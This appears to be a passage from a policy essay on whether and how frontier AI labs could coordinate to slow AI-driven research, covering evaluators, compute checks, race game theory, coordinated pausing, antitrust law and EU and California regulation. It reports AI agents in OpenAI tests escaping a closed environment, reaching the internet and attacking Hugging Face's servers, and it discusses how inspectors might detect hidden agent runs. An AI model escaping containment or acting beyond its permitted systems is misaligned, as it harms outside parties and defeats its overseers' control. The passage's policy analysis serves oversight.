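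Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, it cannot veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, followed a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing research methods could help rivals race. But METR could still share its main conclusions, and a rival checking whether Anthropic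 has kept a promise needs those more than the methods behind them.

OpenAI's terms could keep more hidden from rivals. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a secret run would probably use one of those. Transluce gives its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on a breach, but not to rival labs. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators may explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

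Even an evaluator that can publish may take months to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. That would be too late if labs could tolerate a lag of only three months.

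An agreement could avoid this delay by requiring the evaluator to issue a short statement every week, telling the other labs only whether the lab had kept to its limits. The evaluator would publish the evidence later. If trusted, these statements could also clear a lab of suspicion. That could be as valuable as exposing a violation, because a false alarm was enough to end restraint in the repeated game.

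### Who pays them

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading lab.

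METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, though it used Anthropic's models for free in its data analysis. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent if its work depends on access to the lab. A lab that dislikes a report can decline to invite its writers back, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid displeasing it. A law could remove this pressure by guaranteeing them access, and Amodei has proposed that legislation on the most advanced AI should provide for embedded evaluators.

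### Checking computing use

Large runs need large numbers of chips, which are expensive and hard to move, so computing use seems a natural thing to check. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots matched the training history the lab reported. Tracking chip sales would make it harder for a lab to build up a hidden supply.

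A system that checks snapshots of the model weights on a lab's chips would miss most agent runs. Training changes the weights, so a series of snapshots reveals it, but an agent run uses a finished model whose weights stay the same. A snapshot would show which model a chip was running, but not whether the model was serving a customer or working toward a goal the lab had set.

Metering total computing use would not help much either. Willison estimates that the text from OpenAI's mathematics agents was worth $15 million at public prices. That is about 4% of the roughly $400 million OpenAI took in during the 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes run, based on revenue of over $40 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because the revenue includes subscriptions and the $15 million also covers OpenAI's attempts on other problems. Still, the run could easily have gone unnoticed among ordinary changes in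 customer demand.

Inspectors could instead pick chips and moments at random and ask the lab to show what each chip was doing. If a secret run took 4% of the lab's computing power, 100 random checks would have a 98% chance of catching it. If it took 0.1%, the chance would be less than 10%. The inspectors could also rerun some of the work to check that the lab had not altered its logs.

Random checks work only if inspectors know about every chip a lab uses, including those it rents from cloud companies. Inspectors must also be able to recognise a run disguised as a customer's job, which may mean reading customers' private data. Labs are reluctant to share even totals, and Anthropic says it cannot publish computing information because it is commercially sensitive. When Anthropic called earlier in 2026 for a coordinated pause that labs could verify, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated,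 verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that labs had no way to confirm that their rivals had stopped.

For now, embedded evaluators, who already work inside the labs' security arrangements, are probably the most practical inspectors. METR has seen Anthropic's data on training compute and AI use, so some of the necessary access already exists. But six people cannot follow tens of thousands of agents themselves, and would have to rely on random checks and automated tools.

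### Whether openness makes a race safer

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs should be able to see each other's internal progress. In "Racing to the Precipice", Armstrong and colleagues find nearly the opposite, that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

Suppose two teams run that race with μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, so that capability varies widely and each team only partly minds losing. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 3%. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the chance rises to about 10%.

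With full knowledge, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety. If it were any more careful, its rival would gain by cutting precautions and overtaking it. When *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Openness does no harm when one team is far ahead, but it does a great deal of harm when the race is close, and leading AI labs are usually only months apart.

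In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study how investment in safety changes when competitors differ in capability and do not know by how much.

The two results differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once. A team that learns its rival is close behind can cut its precautions, but it cannot promise to slow down if the rival does, or threaten to speed up if the rival doesn't. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment, so a firm that sees its rival's progress can make its own restraint depend on that progress.

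The two models also treat safety differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams gain speed by giving up safety, so a team that learns a rival is close takes fewer precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a pace the firms don't affect, and danger arises only when a firm gets ahead of it. Real labs respond to each other over months, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they can also cut back on monitoring to finish first, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

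Armstrong and colleagues' model probably fits best when labs are competing for a single prize and have no agreement to protect. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes run because of a rumour about a rival's progress, and labs would hear more news of this kind in a more open industry.

An agreement on agent runs could reduce this problem by revealing what labs do rather than how capable their models are. If a rival reads that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it has a reason to hurry. Reading that Anthropic stayed within its limit last week instead gives it a reason to stay within its own. A rival could still guess something about a lab's progress from the number of agent-hours the lab uses.

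## Voluntary agreements between labs

A lab's weekly statement that it has stayed within its limit is useful only if it has accepted a limit. Until a law sets one, labs have to set their own. They can declare that slower development would be good, promise to slow down if others do, or sign a contract. These options have very different effects on how rivals respond.

### How a promise changes a rival's choice

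A lab faces no penalty for ignoring a declaration. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a lab got 3 if both labs held back, 4 if it alone ran the experiment, 1 if both ran it, and 0 if it alone held back. A declaration by lab B that it will hold back leaves these payoffs unchanged, so lab A's best response is still to run. In a stag hunt, each lab does best by holding back if the other does too, so B's declaration can lead A to hold back if A believes it.

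A conditional commitment takes the form "we will hold back if you do". If lab B could bind itself to copy lab A, A would be choosing between a payoff of 3, if both hold back, and 1, if both run, so it would do best to hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma. Such a commitment is hard to make binding because once A has stopped, B gets 3 by keeping its word and 4 by breaking it. A therefore needs some reason besides goodwill to trust B, such as a penalty or the prospect of many more rounds.

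Two conditional commitments can also change nothing. If each lab says it will stop when the other does, both can race for years without breaking their word. One way to avoid this is an agreement that takes effect only when every lab has signed it. With two labs, a lab that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs and 1 if it doesn't, because the agreement doesn't take effect. A lab that refuses gets 1 either way, so signing is safe as long as the agreement holds afterwards. With more labs, the number of signatures required matters a lot. If an agreement among four labs takes effect after three signatures, each lab would prefer to stay out while the other three sign.

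If the penalty for breaking a binding contract is large enough and a court will enforce the contract, restraint becomes a rival's best response even when the labs have little trust in each other.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how a conditional commitment between labs could operate. Their scheme has five steps:

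1. Developers or outside organisations test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or planning over long periods.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause the same activities. The news can come from the developer, from a public announcement, or from an auditor who works for all of them.
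4. The developer contains the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

A lab cannot restrict access to a model that anyone can download, so members of the scheme would have to keep their most capable models closed. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail and which other models count as similar. They want the bar for failure to be high because a pause is intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. A survey they cite found that 93% of 51 experts thought labs should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though this is easier to agree with while "sufficiently" remains undefined.

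The scheme reduces the penalty for honesty. Suppose both labs are running experiments and A discovers a dangerous failure. If A pauses alone, its payoff drops from 1 to 0, but if B has to pause too, A's payoff rises to 3. B is still tempted to carry on. The leading lab may also avoid looking hard for failures, while a lab that is behind might not mind finding one. A shared auditor who runs the tests would help with both problems.

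### A failed agent run under the scheme

Alaga and Schuett's tests measure what a model can do. An agent run can also fail because of what the agents did under particular conditions, so a version of their scheme for agent runs needs to be triggered by an event, such as an agent reaching a system outside its permitted environment.

Under that trigger, OpenAI would have had to pause its cybersecurity tests in late May 2026, when one of its teams saw agents getting onto the internet, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But somebody has to recognise the event and act on it, and a month later OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a suspicious run continue. An outside auditor who saw the same alerts and had no stake in finishing the test might well have stopped the run.

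Other labs would have heard in May or June rather than late July, and Anthropic could have begun reviewing its own tests that much earlier.

For agent runs, "similar" should probably refer to the set-up more than the model. The danger at OpenAI came from combining many persistent agents with weakened safeguards and a way onto the internet. Rivals could have suspended tests of that kind and carried on with ordinary coding work. A lab gives up little in such a narrow pause, so it has less reason to cheat.

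The hardest part is deciding when to resume. Suppose agents in a given setup break out once every 10,000 agent-hours on average, and breakouts are independent of each other. A trial of 10,000 agent-hours would finish without a breakout 37% of the time, and a trial of 30,000 would do so 5% of the time. At the same rate, a run of 880,000 agent-hours, the most that the Navier–Stokes effort can have used, would average about 88 breakouts. Longer runs therefore need longer trials beforehand.

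In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic stopped some of their training. This looked a little like coordinated pausing, but no other lab had a duty to do anything, and each of the two decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts could condemn a joint pause *per se*, because it would formally be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

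Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and the legal risk differs greatly between them. The ratings here follow Felstead's analysis.

| Version | Why the other labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | public pressure | low |
| Joint agreement | they promised each other | high |
| Shared auditor | each has a contract with the auditor | moderate |
| Legal duty | the law requires it | very low |

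Using a shared auditor is easier to defend because the labs sign nothing with each other. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, as it would under a joint restraint.

Courts may not accept safety as a defense either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI labs, since the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a lab's lawyers must also consider the years of litigation before any such ruling, the prospect of triple damages and class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

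The prospect of a lawsuit lowers the payoff from joint restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.7, expected legal costs above about 7% of the value of pacing would make the labs race. Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so a lab that defected from an illegal agreement might owe its partners nothing.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and penalties) are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed. A vague declaration is legally much safer than a precise conditional commitment, but much less likely to change what a rival does.

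Much useful cooperation carries less antitrust risk than a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, reports of incidents and near misses, shared computing power for safety work, and common technical standards. The antitrust concerns he examines are output limits, price fixing, dividing up markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information. An agreed cap on agent-hours probably comes closest to an output limit, since it restricts the research behind new products. A common standard for containing agents is less risky because it restricts how labs run experiments rather than how many they run. Incident reports are safer still, as long as they leave out release dates and research plans.

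### Proposals for an exemption, and the official response

Felstead's November 2025 paper proposes new laws modelled on existing protections for information sharing and joint research, along with guidance from the antitrust agencies, so that labs know in advance what is allowed. One such existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the authorities. This kind of law suits joint testing better than an agreement to stop experiments.

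Guidance would partly replace the joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had from 2000 until 2024. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI labs.

Officials have been much less receptive to an exemption. On 15 September, three days after Amodei asked for permission to coordinate, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration,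 that the labs want protection from competitors. The article describes the exemption they sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver.

Congress has shown some interest in an antitrust exemption for AI labs. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt in September. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. This is part of a wider charge that the labs want rules that suit themselves.

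Antitrust specialists mostly prefer guidance to an exemption from antitrust law. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of a panel of experts, and almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. Several suggested that the labs ask the Justice Department for a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. One was wary of letting agencies trade competition against safety, because people could then demand the same treatment for other social goals. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

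A business review letter seems a sensible first step for agent runs. The labs could submit a specific plan, such as reporting every escape to a shared auditor and suspending similar tests for two weeks. The response would give them the federal government's position on the plan, though it would not protect them from private lawsuits.

### What the labs said from June to September 2026

At the end of a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that if labs could verify one another's compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other leading developers did too. The Institute wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who judges.

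The offer did not specify those terms, and "we expect that we would" is weaker than "we will". A rival that wanted to accept would not have known what to sign or when to stop. Still, the offer was more informative than the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed that letter and no lab paused.

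"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July letter, asked only for the tools to slow automated AI research, in case the world ever needed them. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter did not call for a slower pace now, which made it easier to sign. An early count, based on LinkedIn figures for workforce size, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both companies endorsed the letter.

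The letter could not bind any lab, but it gave rivals some evidence of how each lab's staff would react to a slowdown. Senior researchers who sign such a letter will find it harder to object if their own employer slows down. Each lab may also have learned from the uneven percentages where support for restraint was weakest, although the organisers probably reached some workforces more easily than others.

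*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

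Amodei's essay set out three steps. The first was Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. The second was for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would still seem fast.

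None of the four named a rate of progress, a date or a trigger. Amodei said some coordination would need government support, and asked for a waiver covering certain safety conversations between labs. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared both companies to slow down without the government, and said the effort would otherwise look like a bid to shape regulation in their favour.

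On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They claim that the statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

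The public evidence for the alleged agreement looks weak. Three executives praised an essay by a fourth, and none of them committed to any action on the speed of development. The plaintiffs would presumably need evidence of private dealings or an understanding behind the posts. But even a weak case gives each company's lawyers a reason to advise against more specific promises, which are the ones that could affect a rival's plans.

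### The White House Accord

On 29 September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

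The Accord sets deadlines, which makes it easier to check than anything the labs said on 12 September. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask whether Meta has an auditor. But both deadlines concern how a company supervises itself, so a lab could meet them while running more agents for longer than ever. They should also raise few antitrust problems, because hiring an auditor does not limit anyone's output.

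If the labs are in a stag hunt, small promises might still help by letting each lab see whether the others keep their word. How much a lab learns depends on how much sacrifice the promise requires. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival is sincere, and that a sincere rival always meets its deadlines. If a deadline requires so little sacrifice that an insincere rival would meet it 80% of the time, seeing the rival meet it raises the lab's confidence only to about 45%. If an insincere rival would meet it just 20% of the time, confidence rises to 77%, well above the 50% needed in the stag hunt at the start. Forming a safety team is closer to the first case, especially for labs that already have one. Accepting an auditor with the right to stop an agent run would be a much better test of sincerity.

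### What the labs did next

The labs kept releasing new models. OpenAI launched two within about two weeks of Altman's post, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. Google released its four Gemini 4 models that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to its announcement.

Releases are a poor measure of pacing because labs prepare them months ahead, and several small releases may add less capability than one large one. A lab could also slow its research and still sell everything it had already built.

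OpenAI and Anthropic each held back in some ways, but they acted separately, and OpenAI was partly responding to its own accidents. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after agents had again escaped from a closed test environment. Altman had said that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Both labs gave outside evaluators access. On 30 November, eleven weeks after the essay, Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and the six-week delay to its next pretraining run.

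### Anthropic's pace of development

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article by Chan and Huamani (2026), made the most damaging comparison between words and conduct. Published on 5 November, it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, a figure from METR's eleven-week assessment inside the company.

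METR based it on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to METR, this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Some acceleration seems likely, but its size is much less certain than the headline suggests.

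These figures cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down after 12 September. METR's comparison covers about a year, and only the last 47 days of its visit came after the essay. If Anthropic had been improving at twice its old rate until 12 September, then immediately returned to the old rate, the average for the year would still have been about 1.9 times the old rate. The doubling was also part of Amodei's argument, since he wrote in his essay that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and gave that as a reason to slow down.

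METR also saw no bottleneck that would soon hold back further acceleration, and it judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration already under way. A rival that relied on that report would have underestimated Anthropic's pace.

METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help (1.9 minus 80% of 0.9). Limiting what agents do in research would then be one of the strongest ways for a lab to slow down, though Anthropic's 14-day wait limits this only briefly.

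### Were the pledges empty?

A sceptic can point out that the labs' leaders could have been specific but were not. Altman said that OpenAI could start without an exemption, so it had little excuse to blame the law. Any lab could have published a pledge to cap its own agent-hours once two rivals signed the same pledge. That might have raised legal questions, but requesting a business review letter would at least have shown serious intent. Meanwhile, the labs all kept the publicity from 12 September and the revenue from new models.

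The labs can be judged more charitably by what they actually promised. Anthropic's June offer depended on other labs verifiably stopping, and they did not. The tools requested in the July letter do not yet exist. Amodei said that pacing would not mean halting. He also listed coordination between labs as a step that needed government help, but officials were openly suspicious of the idea. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as obstacles from the first week. Evaluators also need time to settle in, and training schedules take months to change.

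The charitable reading is right that none of the labs appears to have broken a promise about its pace, but they could hardly have done so, since none had said what its pace would be. Google could endorse the direction of Amodei's essay and then release four models without contradicting anything Hassabis had written. The declarations therefore gave rivals little reason to change their plans.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that the statements were more than publicity, because it was for a specific period and required a sacrifice. Anthropic would have put more pressure on rivals by making a conditional offer, for instance to extend the delay from six weeks to twelve if OpenAI and Google also delayed their next training runs. Rivals would then have had something to gain by slowing down, which they would have lost by refusing.

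## How regulation changes the payoffs

Unlike a rival's conditional offer, a law applies whether or not a lab accepts it. Governments have four main ways to make a reckless run less attractive. Fines lower the payoff from breaking a rule even if nothing goes wrong, while liability lowers it only if someone is harmed. Requiring permission for a run or release removes that option unless a regulator approves. A mandatory waiting period reduces what a lab gains by being first.

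### How large a fine has to be

The race game that Fernández Domingos and Han used in their experiment can put numbers on this. A company that always develops unsafely loses everything it earned with probability *p*. These are a company's payoffs when *p* is 0.3:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × 0.7 = 85.1 | 68 × 0.7 = 47.6 |

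Without a penalty, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. If an unsafe company expects to pay a penalty *F*, unsafe play against a safe rival is worth 85.1 − *F*, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once *F* reaches about 26.1. Against an unsafe rival, unsafe play is worth 47.6 − *F*, compared with 5.4 for safe play, so mutual racing stops being an equilibrium only when *F* passes 42.2.

When the expected penalty is between the two figures, the law turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each company still has to trust the other to obey. With an expected penalty of 30, a company should play safe only if it is at least 76% sure that its rival will, while with an expected penalty of 40 it needs to be only 14% sure.

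These are expected penalties. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fines must be twice as large, at 52.2 and 84.4. If it catches one in ten, even the smaller fine must be 261, more than twice what a company can earn in the whole race.

The calculation also assumes that the company pays the fine whatever happens to it. This is a simplification, because a company that has lost everything cannot pay. If only companies that escape a setback pay, the two figures rise to 37.3 and 60.3.

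A brief violation is harder to deter than a long one. A company that is unsafe in the first of nine rounds and safe afterwards beats an always-safe rival, with only a 3% risk of a setback. It expects about 107 points instead of 59, so the penalty for that single round would have to be about 48 points to deter it. A fine that grew with the number of unsafe rounds, and reached 26.1 only after nine, would be too small. For agent runs, this suggests a heavy penalty for the first unmonitored run rather than a fine that builds up with each run.

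The fine also has to be larger when the danger is smaller, because the companies then have less fear of their own to hold them back:

| Maximum risk *p* | Penalty that makes mutual restraint an equilibrium | Penalty that ends mutual racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.4 | 55.8 |
| 0.3 | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 28.6 |
| 0.7 | none needed | 15.0 |

### Liability, permission and waiting periods

Liability scales with the danger because a lab pays only when something goes wrong, so a regulator doesn't have to decide in advance which runs are unsafe. But it has no effect in the race game, because a setback wipes out everything the company has earned and leaves it nothing to pay damages with. Those damages would have to be at least 87 points for the expected penalty to reach 26.1. Compulsory insurance would help because the company would pay the premium before any accident.

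A permit requirement can block a run rather than make it expensive, but it does not discourage a lab from proposing an unsafe one. If a lab whose plan fails review can do the safe version instead, it loses nothing by submitting the unsafe version first and hoping the reviewer misses the problem. A permit system therefore depends heavily on the reviewer's skill, and it delays careful labs as well as careless ones.

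A waiting period can make safe play the best choice whatever the rival does, without any fine. If the wait cancels an unsafe company's speed advantage, that company ties with a safe rival and they split the prize. Even if it keeps its higher earnings in every round, unsafe play against a safe rival is worth only (21.6 + 50) × 0.7 = 50.1, less than the 59 from playing safe. Against an unsafe rival, a safe company gets 55.4, more than the 47.6 it would get by playing unsafe too.

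Real proposals for waiting periods apply to careful and careless labs alike, so a lab that is six weeks ahead stays six weeks ahead. They work by limiting how much of an advantage those six weeks give. As in the earlier example of a six-week pause, the same delay leaves a lab further behind when AI improves faster. A waiting period that kept AI from speeding up its own development would therefore give labs less reason to fear falling behind.

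### What the EU can do to a lab

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that the office could demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, and in extreme cases restrict a model's availability in Europe (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

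The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The Commission can also fine a company that fails to supply documents it requests.

A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. That is about 80 times what the text from OpenAI's mathematics agents would have cost at public prices, so even a one-in-ten chance of the full fine could make a single run unattractive. The fine would be a much weaker deterrent to a strategy of racing. In the game, the 26.1 points needed to sustain restraint are about 21% of what an unsafe winner earns, while 3% of those earnings would be less than 4 points. The comparison is loose because points represent net gains, whereas the fine is based on turnover and can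 be a large share of profit for a company with thin margins.

Keeping a model off the European market could hurt a lab more than a fine. But this doesn't threaten a lab that never meant to sell the model, as with the main model in the attack on Hugging Face.

That attack and Anthropic's similar incidents are the Act's first real test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission says it is still assessing the replies.

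The Commission is acting on incidents that both labs themselves disclosed. Fines could therefore discourage labs from looking for accidents, just as bad publicity can. The power to fine a lab for withholding documents helps only once the Commission knows what to ask for. Greatly reducing fines for labs that report promptly would help more.

### Does the Act cover an internal run?

The Act exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about how far this protects the labs. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had said in June that the Act already covered AI agents because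 it is technology-neutral (Axios, *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026). Her statement doesn't settle how far the exemption reaches, because a law can cover agents in general and still exempt the tests a lab runs on them.

The most detailed analysis is by Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, who considers the question open but leans towards covering much internal use. The argument depends on four provisions:

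- Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it for their own use.
- Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it puts into service. An agent is such a system, because it combines a model with tools.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
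- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before the company puts it into service or on the market.

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, because the Act's preamble distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. The Act defines neither term, so he borrows a definition from the EU's law on chemicals, which limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with quantities below a tonne a year. By that analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be exempt, but using agents to improve the next commercial model would not. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider.

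On this reading, the Act probably covers a run in which agents help build a lab's next model if the lab's European staff use the agents or their output. If everybody involved is in California and nothing from the run reaches Europe, the Act may not apply.

It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI can argue that it was testing a research model before putting it into service, which Article 2(8) appears to exempt. If other models in the test were already on sale, the Commission could reply that developers of powerful models on the market have duties throughout a model's life. It could also argue that agents attacking another company's servers are no longer just being tested. If OpenAI's argument succeeds, labs will have a reason to describe more of their runs as tests.

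### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their most capable models (quoted in Pistillo). It therefore covers agent runs that EU law may not, but only the most dangerous ones. As passed in 2025, the law counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far below both thresholds.

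The 2025 text also limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, less than a tenth of what the output of OpenAI's mathematics agents would have cost. A penalty that small will not change a lab's choice by itself. The law probably has more effect by requiring a lab to put its assessment in writing, because a lab that ignores its own warnings is in a weak position if someone later sues.

### Amodei's five principles

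Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" proposed a federal law based on five principles. Parekh notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use.
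3. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
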